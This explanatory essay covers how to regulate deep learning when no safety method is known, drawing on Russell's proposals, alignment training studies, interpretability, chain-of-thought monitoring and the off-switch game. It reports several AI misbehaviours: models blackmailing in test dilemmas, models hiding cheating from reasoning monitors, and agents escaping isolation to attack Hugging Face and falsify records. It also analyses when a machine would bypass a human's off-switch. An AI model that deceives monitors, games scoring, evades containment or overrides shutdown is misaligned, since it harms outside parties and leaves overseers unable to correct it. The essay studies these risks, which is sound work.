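# Regulating machine learning methods when no technical safety solution exists

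## What is the difficulty in regulating a method nobody knows how to make safe?

Deep learning is the method behind today's leading artificial intelligence (AI) systems, including chatbots such as ChatGPT. A developer trains a large network of adjustable numbers on data, and the system's behaviour comes from that training rather than from instructions written by a programmer. These systems now write software, answer graduate-level science questions and carry out long tasks with little supervision. Nobody can yet show that a much more capable system of the same kind would stay under human control.

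Laws on dangerous products usually draw on knowledge that engineers already have. A nuclear regulator, for example, can point to standard reactor designs with well-understood safety properties. Engineers lack that knowledge for advanced AI, which raises the questions of whether regulators may restrict a method before anyone has a safe alternative, and whether AI research must start again from different foundations before people can control advanced AI. The answers depend on how developers build these systems and on what a regulator has to know before writing a rule.

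### How developers make a deep-learning system

The network consists of layers of simple calculating units called neurons. Each connection between neurons has a strength, called a weight. When the network makes a mistake in training, an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to improve the output. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 independent experts, gives the example of an image network. Its early layers might come to detect edges, though nobody programs them to, and its deeper layers combine simple features into faces.

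A language model learns by predicting the next word. *Written Testimony of Stuart Russell*, which the Berkeley computer scientist gave to a US Senate subcommittee in 2023, gives the example of a model that only counts pairs of words and so records that "happy birthday" is more common than "happy under". Text from such a model hardly looks like English. A model that uses the three preceding words produces text that is fairly grammatical but incoherent in theme. The version of ChatGPT that Russell described used the preceding 3,000 words. It had 175 billion adjustable numbers, had trained on several hundred billion words, and could produce arguments several paragraphs long.

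This stage, pre-training, takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Further tuning then turns the model into a product. For ChatGPT, pairs of paid workers held many thousands of conversations, with one asking questions and the other playing a polite and helpful machine, and developers trained the model on the transcripts. Thousands of people then ranked the model's possible answers. The system learned a measure of quality from the rankings and used it to improve its output. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. For mathematics and computer code, developers can instead reward answers that turn out to be correct. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* attributes a growing share of recent progress to this kind of tuning. Developers also connect models to tools such as web browsers and memory, which makes them agents, systems that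 take actions over many steps to reach a goal.

Training with human feedback made ChatGPT less likely to give dangerous advice, but did not stop it entirely. The training also did not give the system a rule against such advice that somebody could later look up.

For most of AI's history, engineers broke a problem into parts, worked out each part mathematically and combined them, and they could usually predict what a change would do. The developer of a deep network, by contrast, can inspect every weight and still not know how the system will respond to an untried input. Russell gave an example from his own research group, in which an average player beat Go programs rated more than 1,000 points above the best human player. The player used an odd but legal style that would have given a human opponent no trouble, and nobody could have inferred the programs' weakness to it from their ratings.

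### The control problem

The control problem is how humans can permanently keep power over machines more capable than they are. Alan Turing raised it in a 1951 lecture, where he told his audience to "expect the machines to take control" at some stage. The worry applies even if the machines are not conscious, just as a stronger chess program beats a person because it is more competent, whether or not it feels anything.

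Russell traces the danger to what he calls the standard model of AI, in which people build machines that optimise a fixed objective and then supply the objective. The machine may then do exactly what it was asked to do with bad results, as when King Midas got his wish. In a 2020 Carnegie Council podcast, Russell and the host, Alex Woodson, discussed a modern case in which Google's image software labelled a person as a gorilla. Developers typically train such software to make as few mistakes as possible, with every mistake counting the same. But with about 20,000 categories of object, there are some 400 million ways to mistake one for another, and nobody has ever written down how bad each one is. Google found out that its objective was wrong only after the software had mislabelled someone.

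A machine with a wrong objective causes embarrassment if it is weak, but a much more capable one would have reason to stop people from switching it off, since it cannot achieve its objective once it is off. Developers of language models also do not know what objectives their systems have. A system that learns to imitate human writing may pick up human aims, such as persuading people or getting rich. Russell's preferred remedy is the assistance game, a formal model in which a machine serves a person's preferences while remaining uncertain about what they are.

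There is still disagreement about how close the danger is. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which drew on evidence from before December 2025, held that current systems lacked the capabilities for a loss of control but were improving in relevant areas. InternetUA's *Не сповільнювати, а сертифікувати* (2026) reports that by September 2026, OpenAI's agents had built a secret network to coordinate with one another and had got around their restrictions.

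### What a regulator has to know

A performance standard sets a required result but not the means of achieving it. For example, a rule might cap workers' exposure to a chemical and let each factory decide how to stay under the cap. The regulator must then be able to measure the result, but *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) points out that the outputs that matter are often difficult or very expensive to assess.

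A rule of this kind can still work when a system is opaque. A neural network that helps to drive a car may be as hard to interpret as a chatbot, but a regulator can count crashes. Russell calculated for Woodson that a taxi driver who works eight hours a day for ten years spends about 100 million seconds at the wheel, and a good one does so without a serious accident. Russell thought the public would want a machine to be ten times better than that, which is a demanding but measurable standard.

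Loss of control can't be counted this way. The regulator wants zero events, and the first might be irreversible, so risk has to be measured entirely through tests that stand in for real use. These tests are poor substitutes at present. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evaluation gap" between results in pre-release tests and usefulness or risk in the world, and notes that models now distinguish tests from real use more often. The New Lines Institute (2026), in a policy paper on machine learning, adds that benchmark scores have risen without matching gains in reliability or performance guarantees.

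A design standard prescribes how to build a product, so the regulator needs a design known to be safe. Coglianese and Lazer call this technology-based regulation and say it works best where firms are similar and their technology is stable. AI developers are similar in that most leading models use the transformer network design, but their training methods change quickly. The larger obstacle is that regulators have no safe method to prescribe. A law could require every developer to use human feedback, and inspectors could check that they had, but Russell told the Senate that such methods are "highly porous" and compared them to reactors that leak all the time and often explode.

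Licensing makes sale or use depend on official permission. It need not be onerous. Russell observed that an American restaurant needs about ten kinds of permit, yet some 50,000 new restaurants open each year. But an official has to judge each application against a measurement or a template, and both are still missing.

A ban on all deep learning would require very little knowledge, but it would remove speech recognition and machine translation along with anything dangerous. A targeted ban needs a definition of the dangerous class, and a general-purpose model is hard to define by its purpose. *Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation* (2025) gives generality and adaptability as reasons why generative AI, which produces text or images, is a poor target for regulation.

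Coglianese and Lazer think a regulator's hardest case is when it can neither measure the output nor prescribe a technology. They see a strong argument in that case for management-based regulation, in which the law requires firms to study their own hazards and plan against them. American meat and poultry processors work under such rules, which the Department of Agriculture issued in 1996. Each firm must find the points in its production where it can stop contamination, set a limit for each point and keep records. Twelve AI companies did something comparable in 2025, mostly without being legally required to, when they published or updated frameworks for managing the risks of their most capable models.

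Requiring firms to plan for their own risks has an important weakness for advanced AI, because it relies on the firm knowing more than the regulator about how to control the risk. A meat processor can find out what temperature kills the bacteria. An AI developer has no equivalent figure to put in a plan against loss of control, for much the same reasons that the regulator has none. Developers do know more about their own systems than any government does, so planning duties may still bring useful information to light, but these duties cannot supply a safety method that nobody has.

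If nobody can show whether a system is safe or dangerous, it goes on sale when an agency must show danger before acting, and stays off the market when the developer must first show safety. *The Limits of Performance-Based Regulation* treats the allocation of this burden of proof as one of several features that distinguish performance-based rules from one another, but it may decide the outcome for a method nobody knows how to make safe.

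### Russell on regulation, 2020 to 2023

In the 2020 interview, Russell called the standard model "a poor engineering approach" and proposed to get rid of it. He told Woodson he had heard no coherent objection, but he granted that it was reasonable to ask whether people would have to keep using the old kind of AI until the new kind exists. He answered that researchers should build the new approach into the techniques people need. An image classifier that was uncertain about how serious its errors were would be a start, but no such algorithm existed. He did not suggest that anyone stop using the old kind in the meantime.

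In the same conversation, Russell did argue against allowing autonomous weapons, and he regretted that several governments were blocking a treaty. But the dangerous class is fairly easy to define in that case, as weapons that can kill without a person pressing the button.

*If We Succeed* (Russell, 2022) argued that researchers must first agree on design templates for provably beneficial AI, so that policymakers have "concrete guidance on what sorts of regulations might make sense." Russell called the standard model of AI "a mistake", but he still put the science before the law. Two of his expectations made that order easier to accept. He thought general-purpose AI still needed conceptual breakthroughs whose timing nobody could predict. He also thought it likely that within a decade the field would move away from pure deep learning, towards systems composed of parts with clear meanings. If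 so, the field might move to better foundations with little pressure from the law.

By the time of the Senate testimony, the second expectation looked doubtful. Billions of dollars a month were going into language models, and Russell thought developers were unlikely to abandon them soon. Every AI researcher he had spoken to in the previous year felt that machines with general human-level abilities were much closer than previously estimated. He still believed that scaling alone would probably not be enough to produce them, but he no longer wanted to rely on having time, so he argued for preparing early even if that left time to spare.

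So he reversed the order and put proof of safety before deployment. He told the senators that in aviation, pharmaceuticals and nuclear power, a provider must show that a product meets specified safety criteria before anyone may deploy or sell it. "If that's not possible, so be it," he said. This was a different answer to the question he had called reasonable in 2020. If the new kind of AI does not exist yet, people may have to go without.

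Russell's technical assessment had hardly changed. In the same testimony he admitted that nobody could state a useful criterion that would prohibit exactly the systems that pose an existential risk (a risk of human extinction or a comparable catastrophe), or identify the earlier systems whose further development might lead to them. He also said there was no accepted template with reasonably guaranteed safety properties. His own proposal, assistance games, was "far from sufficiently well developed" to serve as one.

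The principle from aviation requires a provider to meet specified criteria, but Russell concedes that nobody can yet specify the most important one. Applied strictly, the principle would keep every highly capable system off the market until somebody can. Russell recommended something more modest, a set of basic requirements that are necessary for safety but not sufficient. A provider would have to withdraw any system that copies itself, breaks into other computers or helps people make biological weapons, and would need a working mechanism for shutting down every copy. These are performance standards for behaviour that an inspector can observe. Developers cannot reliably prevent such behaviour, so Russell expected the rules to push them into research on predictability and control, as technology-forcing rules are meant to do.

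Another gap in the aviation principle is that it covers only deployment and sale, while a dangerous AI system might do harm inside the company training it. Russell suggested that governments register hardware, software and possibly large training runs, but a government could not tell from registration alone whether any of these was safe.

Russell has kept to the 2023 position. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, proposed that the leading developers slow down together. According to InternetUA's report on his Guardian article, Russell answered that a new aircraft enters service only after it has passed its tests and received a certificate, and that if this takes more than a year, so be it. The comparison is fair in placing the burden of proving safety on the developer. It is weaker on what the certificate would certify, because aviation authorities have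 airworthiness criteria to apply and AI regulators have no equivalent.

Judge, Nitzberg and Russell (2024) argue in *When Code Isn't Law* that policymakers should not discard the expert agencies that have worked for aircraft and reactors, even though regulators cannot directly analyse or audit a deep-learning system against a rule. Policymakers should contain the risks of today's opaque models while supporting research into designs that people can prove safe. Regulation would then no longer wait for the science, as it had in 2022. They propose a consolidated authority, licences, compulsory disclosure of training data, the power to intervene rapidly, and formal verification, which is a mathematical proof that a system meets a written specification. By their own account, nobody can specify the behaviour of today's models, so formal verification is hard to apply to them and makes most sense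 as a requirement for future designs.

### Restricting the method and replacing it

In his later work, Russell argues for both restriction and new foundations, but these are separate claims. In 2022 he held only the second, calling the standard model a mistake but still wanting a scientific consensus before regulation. Amodei's proposal would restrict companies without requiring new foundations. It includes independent evaluators inside the companies, common standards and possibly state regulation, all to gain time for safety work while training continues. Someone can support all of it and still believe that deep learning will turn out to be controllable.

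One can also doubt the premise behind both. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet and reject the view that it is a separate, potentially superintelligent species. A reader who agrees has little reason to demand new foundations for the sake of control, but could still want strict rules on a medical chatbot that invents its references.

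The two claims also need different evidence. Whether the foundations must change depends on what engineers can achieve with trained networks, which a mathematical result or a series of experiments could in principle answer. Even if nobody could ever verify a large network, legislators would still have to ask whether a restriction would hold across borders, what patients and businesses would lose, and whether it would speed up the search for a replacement or reduce its funding. And if present methods could be made safe after ten more years of work, legislators would still have to decide what developers may sell, or train, in the meantime.

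## How controllable are AI systems built with present methods?

Developers can make AI models behave much better and can measure the improvement on particular tests. As of December 2026, they cannot show that a model will behave well in situations nobody has tried, or that today's training would still work on a model more capable than the people training it. Anthropic has published some of the most encouraging results on safety training, but its researchers still say that aligning superintelligent AI, or getting it to pursue what people want, is an unsolved problem. So the premise that no technical solution exists is right if a solution means demonstrated control of advanced AI.

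Developers rely mainly on training models to behave well, inspecting their internal activity, and reading the reasoning they write before acting. None of these methods is reliable alone, so the International AI Safety Report recommends using several safeguards in layers. Layers help most when they fail for different reasons, but some evidence from 2026 suggests that these methods can fail together.

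### Training on feedback and written principles

Reinforcement learning from human feedback works fairly well for politeness and for refusing plainly harmful requests in conversation. But raters can only reward what they recognise as good, and the measure of quality the system learns from them only approximates their judgement. In 2022 Anthropic introduced constitutional AI, in which a model criticises and rewrites its own answers according to a list of written principles. Anthropic's current "constitution" for its Claude models is a long statement of how they should act and why.

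Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, studied how far such training carries over to unfamiliar situations. They started from a 2025 Anthropic finding that models from across the industry sometimes behaved terribly in fictional dilemmas. In one dilemma, an AI agent with access to company email learned both that a man was about to wipe it and that he was having an affair, and some models blackmailed him.

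Claude 4's safety training consisted almost entirely of ordinary chat, without tools such as email. Kutasov and colleagues concluded that the model filled the resulting gap with what it had learned in pre-training, probably including science fiction about rogue machines. Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse, for instance, when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude.

They first tried training on about 10,000 generated transcripts in which an assistant faces a temptation similar to the one in the test and resists it. This helped surprisingly little, and changing the reasons given in the transcripts worked much better. The table shows how often Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved, averaged over three dilemmas (blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime). A token is a word or part of a word.

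| Extra training data | Rate of misbehaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Refusals in similar dilemmas, 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, with answers that reason about ethics | about 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind, 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma themselves, 3 million tokens | about 1% |
| The same advice, without a last step in which Claude rewrites each answer to fit the constitution | 19% |

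In the advice transcripts, the assistant never faces temptation or uses a tool. It only tells a troubled user what it thinks they should do. Yet training on this small set lowered the blackmail score as much as training on a set of test-like dilemmas 28 times its size, and the resulting model also did best on a broader automated audit. The model trained on the dilemmas didn't show a matching improvement on the audit. A regulator who saw only the blackmail score would have rated the two models as equally safe.

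Anthropic had already released a model with this problem, Claude Sonnet 4.5. It was trained on dilemmas similar to the test and almost never committed blackmail, but it misbehaved in very different situations far more often than later models did.

In a separate experiment, the researchers trained a model on documents about the constitution and on fictional stories of AIs behaving admirably, and its blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. In further experiments on a smaller model, the benefit of the constitution documents persisted through later reinforcement learning, which might have been expected to erase it.

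Ordinary experimental work produced real gains on a failure that looked alarming a year earlier, but those gains do not amount to control. Kutasov and colleagues do not believe their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewarded cheating. They cannot fully explain why the methods work, which limits their ability to predict what will happen in a new setting. Claude Opus 4.5 scored zero on the blackmail tests, but the researchers could not rule out situations in which it would choose to take catastrophic action. When they used their own learned measure of human preferences to select training examples, the results were worse than with the simple refusals.

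Later work at the same company gives less reason for optimism about how far training carries over. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, wrote in December that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the May results, in which some training carried over and some did not. A developer therefore has to test its own training to find out whether it carries over.

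Nearly all this evidence comes from the developers, and outsiders can rarely reproduce it. Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*, point out that developers routinely withhold the prompts, scoring rules and model versions that a second team would need. Developers averaged 40 out of 100 on a 2025 transparency index. Vishwarupe and colleagues give the example of Anthropic's April 2026 release of Claude Mythos Preview, which came with a technical report, a risk assessment and independent evaluations. They consider it about the most cooperative disclosure available, but key sections of the risk assessment were redacted.

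### Looking inside the network

Interpretability researchers hope to read a network's internal activity so that engineers do not have to rely on its behaviour in tests. They record which neurons become active on which inputs, propose an explanation of what each neuron detects, and check that explanation by changing the neuron's activity and watching the output.

The early obstacle was that many neurons seemed to respond to several unrelated things. One neuron in an image model, for example, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation, called superposition, was that a network with too few neurons to give each concept its own represents unrelated concepts with the same neurons. Researchers therefore trained a second network to separate the concepts in the first and studied the separated version, which only approximates the original.

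Interpretability teams at Google DeepMind and Anthropic have moved away from trying to explain whole models this way. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Smith and seven colleagues at Google DeepMind announced that their team had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems where they could measure progress. Anthropic's team used to aim at a full account of a model's mechanisms, which has proved difficult, and Lindsey now gives priority to work that should help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Translating internal activity into ordinary text has been more successful. Anthropic runs monitors based on such translations on its products, but Lindsey does not consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

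Some researchers in the field still pursue the larger goal. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that researchers misread the early evidence. He went back to InceptionV1, an old image model in which almost no neuron in the last layer made sense. He reports that ordinary improvements to the design, with no change in size or training data, make 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret. He thinks researchers can now understand most neurons in language models with up to trillions of adjustable numbers.

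Cammarata offers this as a working hypothesis. It would be very good news if it held, but much of the control problem would remain. A person can know what every part of a chess program does without being able to predict its next move, and control requires knowing what a system will do in new circumstances. Interpretability tools might sooner provide warnings, which would be useful even if the tools explained very little. For example, they might show that a model's activity while it gives an innocent answer resembles its activity when it lies.

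### Reading a model's written reasoning

Most leading models write out intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought, before they answer or act. A second model can read these steps and alert a person if they contain a plan to cheat or do harm. This method is cheap to run and needs no theory of neural networks. It works because models solve hard problems more easily when they write out their steps, and because those steps have mostly disclosed what the models plan to do. In the transcripts that Kutasov and colleagues published, models that go on to commit blackmail often first explain why it is the most effective option.

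This frankness is a by-product of training, and training can remove it. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, separate from any production model, in which a penalty for cheating also applied to the model's written reasoning. According to the figures quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), signs of cheating in the model's solutions rose by 26% over the course of training, while words related to cheating became 61% less frequent in its reasoning. The share of shortcuts that the model failed to mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

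If the signs of cheating track real cheating, then for every 100 shortcuts the model took at the start of the run, it took about 126 at the end. Because it also mentioned them less often, the number that someone reading its reasoning would miss rose from about 11 to about 46. In a comparable run where the penalty could not reach the reasoning, mentions of cheating stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop in mentions. This was one small run, so the exact sizes may not carry over to other models. The direction of the change is worrying because the developer was trying to discourage cheating and would have seemed to succeed, judging by the model's reasoning alone.

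Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, cite the episode as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. A ban on such penalties is one of the few design standards for frontier models that a regulator could write now, because engineers know what to avoid and an inspector could examine the training set-up. But Google applied the penalty by accident, so a company's promise to avoid it would not be enough.

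The method has another weakness that no such rule would fix. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning less informative to a monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. A model that can solve problems this way can also plan without leaving a written record for a monitor to check. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, reported that such models are becoming harder to oversee. These trends are partly why Lindsey's team is in a hurry to build monitors that read models' internal activity.

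### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of its models, with tens of thousands of agents working on separate tasks. Mistakes in the benchmark made some tasks impossible. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files over several days. About 700 then took part in an attack on Hugging Face, an outside company that hosts AI models.

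OpenAI let three outside researchers spend six days on its premises studying what the agents had done. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that the agents were mostly trying to get a passing score on tasks they could not solve. They attacked Hugging Face for clues about how the scoring worked, and stealing the answers seems to have been a lesser motive. Their written reasoning shows that they recognised the attack was outside their assigned task and joined in anyway. Some risked failing their own task to run experiments whose results would help the group, and one agent organised much of the work by handing out hundreds of assignments.

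The agents also mistakenly expected the scoring program to read the records of their work, so they looked for ways to falsify them. Wijk and colleagues found small falsifications in about 7% of the records they evaluated.

The agents had a score to maximise and treated everything in the way as an obstacle. They didn't need to hate people or want power to do this. Roughly this behaviour follows from Russell's criticism of fixed objectives. Their cooperation is harder to derive from his account, because they were separate runs with separate scores and some of them took risks for the others.

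The physicist Barak Shoshany said the incident had "disproven" containment and monitoring. Henry (2026), in *Unread, Not Unreadable*, replies that nobody had tried the relevant monitoring. According to OpenAI, the system it now uses to monitor written reasoning was not running at the time, but would have alerted its security staff more than a day before the break-in. Henry also searched OpenAI's report and the outside investigation, and found no sign that anyone had examined the main model's internal activity.

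Henry is right that the monitor did not fail, since nobody had switched it on. But OpenAI's statement is the company's estimate of how its own product would have performed, and the monitor would have been reading text from agents that were already trying to falsify their records. The result for containment is less ambiguous, because OpenAI meant to isolate the agents and did not succeed. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reported that AI companies can no longer guarantee that agents will stay inside their test environments, and that researchers doubt better security alone would prevent a repeat.

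The incident fell short of a permanent loss of human control over machines. The attack subsided after many of the agents' runs ended, and people could still end them. The main model involved was a research system that OpenAI did not intend to sell, although some agents were based on GPT-5.6 Sol. For regulators, the incident is still a real example of the gap in Russell's aviation principle, because an internal test harmed an outside company.

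### The case for improving present methods

The argument for continuing with deep learning and making it safe step by step goes back at least to a 2016 essay on "prosaic" AI alignment by Paul Christiano, who helped invent training from human feedback. He thought people might build human-level AI by scaling up known techniques, without any new insight into how intelligence works. In that case, safety researchers could already study the relevant kind of system, and it would be odd to wait for a different one. He also thought a failure would be useful, because clear evidence that such systems could not be aligned would help persuade people not to build them.

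Events have supported the first part of the argument. Companies did scale up known techniques, and research on human feedback applied directly to the products that followed. A researcher who had spent those years on a design nobody built would have had less influence on the systems people now use.

Developers can reduce these failures. Kutasov and colleagues describe a routine that is now standard at Anthropic. Researchers find a misbehaviour, guess its cause, test the guess, and look for a remedy that also helps on tests unlike the training. They then apply the remedy to a full-sized model while watching for side effects. Researchers took the blackmail problem through this routine in about a year. Most engineering becomes safe in a similar way. The builders of early aircraft, for example, also worked without a complete theory of flight.

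Jan Leike, a co-author of *Teaching Claude Why*, led alignment research at OpenAI before he moved to Anthropic. He is probably the best-known defender of this view, and in early 2026 he published the essay *Alignment is not solved but it increasingly looks solvable*. Since 2022, his plan for controlling a superintelligence has been to build an AI system that is good at alignment research and safe enough to use, and then have it do much of the remaining work. People would need to align only a system about as capable as they are, which they can still check, and that system would help align the next one.

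Anthropic assigned AI agents to correct ten alignment failures in models and described the results as "early positive signals" that developers could soon automate part of safety training. It measured success with automated audits, which are only a proxy for misbehaviour in real use, and did not test whether the gains last through extensive further training on other tasks.

The plan depends on people's ability to judge the AI's research. A flawed proof that a system is safe may look much like a sound one, and an AI trained to please its assessors has an incentive to produce whichever is easier. Wijk and colleagues already faced a mild form of this problem in the Hugging Face investigation. They had about 1,300 records, each far too long for a person to study closely, so they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents that they call "often-unreliable".

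### Doubts among people who use these methods

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic and co-authored *Teaching Claude Why*, agrees with much of the optimists' evidence. In a November 2025 essay, *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, he called most current language models pretty well aligned. He worries that researchers have not yet met the difficult part. People can still read most of what a model produces and tell whether it is good, so they can correct mistakes. Once models do work that people cannot evaluate, people will be less able to correct them, and will struggle to distinguish a model that behaves well because it has good aims from one that does so because it expects to be checked.

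He also worries about training on long tasks in realistic environments. Developers reward success in such training, and gathering resources or evading limits may help a model succeed at many of the tasks. The training could then strengthen tendencies that earlier safety training had suppressed. According to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, in September 2026 Hubinger put the risk of human extinction from AI within a decade above 10%, but judged current models to be low-risk.

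Christiano is now more alarmed than his 2016 essay might suggest. Forbes Australia reported that he told the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026 that he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years." He worries that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that models are learning to game the grading. The Hugging Face agents fit that description closely. But a takeover within three years would require much more, including models capable of defeating a determined human response, and the incident does not show that such models exist or soon will.

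Hubinger and Christiano question whether the successes so far are representative of what is to come, but neither has shown that deep learning cannot be made safe. The optimists extrapolate from problems that researchers could see and measure. If future problems are of the same kind, researchers may be able to keep finding and fixing them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, writes that Anthropic looks very good to someone who thinks its approaches can solve the problems, but that things look grim for everyone if the problems go well beyond those approaches.

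The evidence as of 2026 seems to favor the doubters on the narrow question of whether anyone can show that control will last. For the optimists to be right, remedies must improve at least as fast as models' ability to evade them. Some remedies have improved, as the blackmail results show, but models' written reasoning has become less informative over the same period. New failures also keep appearing. In July 2026, two months after *Teaching Claude Why* was published, Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* carried case studies of frontier models from several developers that sabotaged code, assisted fraud and falsified labels meant for monitoring AI. The optimists may still be right, but a regulator cannot yet rely on it.

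### What computability theory rules out

The result in *Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained* (2021), by Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues, is sound but covers less than the title suggests. Some writers make the stronger claim that mathematics has already proved superintelligence uncontrollable, and they usually cite this paper.

It builds on Alan Turing's halting problem of 1936. Some computer programs finish and others run for ever, and Turing proved that no program can correctly decide, for every program and every input, which of these will happen. Alfonseca and colleagues ask for a different checker, one that decides whether running a given program on a given input will harm people. Suppose that somebody has built one and that it is always right. Now take any program T and input I, and write a new program that does two things:

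1. Run T on I inside a simulation where it can't hurt anyone.
2. If T finishes, do something harmful.

The new program harms people exactly when T halts on I, so the checker could be used to determine whether any T halts on any I. Turing proved that no procedure can do this for every T and I, so the perfect checker cannot exist. According to the paper, no general procedure can decide whether a program is superintelligent either, for similar reasons.

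The theorem concerns a checker that must handle every possible program and never make a mistake or decline to answer. Real inspectors can instead reject any program they are unsure about, though they will turn away some safe ones. Many compilers, which translate a programmer's code for a machine, already reject some code that would have run without trouble. Inspectors can also require a time limit, and a program that must stop after a fixed number of steps no longer raises the halting problem. A language model does a fixed amount of calculation for each word it produces, so the difficulty arises only when it runs as an agent with no limit on its steps.

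Most importantly, the theorem allows proofs about particular programs. Mathematicians often prove that individual programs halt, and engineers have proved that a small operating-system kernel does what its specification requires. The engineers succeeded because they wrote the kernel with the proof in mind. Building an advanced AI in a comparable way, if it is possible, would require designs quite unlike today's language models.

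The result also gives no special reason to restrict deep learning, because it applies to every general-purpose programming method, including whatever might replace neural networks. The obstacle to proving a present model safe is the more specific problem that Judge and colleagues raised, that nobody can specify its behaviour.

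## Would different foundations make advanced AI controllable?

Different foundations might make advanced AI controllable, but nobody has shown this yet. The best-developed proposals are Stuart Russell's assistance games, Yoshua Bengio's "Scientist AI", and guaranteed safe AI, which relies on mathematical proof. Each proposal's guarantee depends on designers getting something else right, such as the machine's starting beliefs about what people want, the definition of a harmful event, or a mathematical description of the physical world. As of December 2026, none has produced a system that could do the work of today's leading models.

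Russell's group and Bengio's both still use deep networks but want to change what developers train them to do. A ban on deep learning would therefore stop two of the main alternatives along with the methods they are meant to replace.

### Russell's case against the standard model

The standard model of AI is older than deep learning and is used well beyond it. Control engineers minimise a cost function, statisticians minimise an error and economists maximise welfare, and in each case somebody first writes down the objective. Russell thinks AI researchers went wrong by taking a definition of intelligence that suits people and applying it to machines. Under that definition, people act intelligently when their actions serve their own objectives, which people, unlike machines, are entitled to have.

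A fixed objective works well for chess because the rules define winning. It works much less well for medical advice, since the patient, the family and the insurer may want different things and the machine starts with little information about their preferences. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, Russell gives the example of social media, where an algorithm that maximises clicks can learn to change its users so that their clicks become easier to predict. He thinks this may be adding to political extremism.

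Russell would replace the standard model with three principles. The machine's only objective is to satisfy human preferences, it starts out uncertain what those preferences are, and it learns about them from human behaviour. Researchers would then have to rebuild search, planning, reinforcement learning and the rest of the field without assuming a known objective.

Russell's criticism of fixed objectives fits a click-maximising algorithm better than a language model, because nobody writes down the goals a language model should have. He may be right about fixed objectives, but a developer who cannot reliably give a network any chosen aim also cannot reliably give it the aim of serving human preferences.

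### The off-switch game

In an assistance game, a person and a machine receive the same payoff, but only the person knows what determines it. The machine starts by assigning probabilities to a range of guesses, then revises those probabilities as it watches the person act. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses a very small game of this kind to work out when a machine would let someone switch it off.

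The machine can act immediately without consulting the person, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the person either allows the action or switches the machine off. Suppose the machine estimates an 80% chance that the action is worth +10 to the person and a 20% chance that it is worth −20.

- Acting at once is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4.
- Switching itself off is worth 0.
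- Waiting is worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8 if the person always judges rightly, because she allows the good action and stops the bad one.

So the machine waits without needing a rule about obedience, because its payoff is the same as hers and her reaching for the switch is evidence that the action was bad. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if she always judges correctly, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, whatever the machine believes, and is strictly better whenever the machine believes the action could be either good or bad. A machine that is certain of its objective gains nothing by waiting, because her choice gives it no new information.

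People make mistakes, though. Suppose the person judges wrongly with probability *e*, whether the action is good or bad. Waiting now earns 10 only if the action is good and she rightly allows it, and it costs 20 if the action is bad and she wrongly allows it:

0.8 × (1 − *e*) × 10 − 0.2 × *e* × 20 = 8 − 12*e*

This drops below 4, the value of acting at once, when *e* exceeds one third. Beyond that point, the machine bypasses her because it estimates that doing so benefits her more. People would sometimes want this. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, which should not let the toddler switch it off.

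They also analyse a more realistic person, who errs mainly when little is at stake. If the machine's beliefs about the action's value follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², waiting is best when

σ² × *R* > |μ| × *C*

where *R* measures how steeply the person's chance of approving rises with the action's true value, and *C* is the chance that she overrules the machine's best guess. Waiting pays when the machine is uncertain and she judges well. A strong expectation either way makes it pay less.

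Designers could make the machine always wait by making it extremely uncertain, but it would then be of little use to anyone. In the paper's simulations, the machine produced the most value when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Adding more uncertainty made it more likely to wait and less helpful, and the loss was steeper when it had more actions to choose from, as an advanced system would.

### Does deference last?

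The calculation above describes a single moment. As the machine learns more about the person, it becomes more confident about whether an action is good, and her decision adds less value. The table keeps the payoffs at +10 and −20 and varies only the machine's confidence.

| Machine's probability that the action is good | Value of acting at once | Value of waiting for a perfect judge | Error rate above which the machine stops waiting |
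|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4 | 8 | 33% |
| 95% | 8.5 | 9.5 | 9.5% |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% |
| 99.9% | 9.97 | 9.99 | 0.2% |

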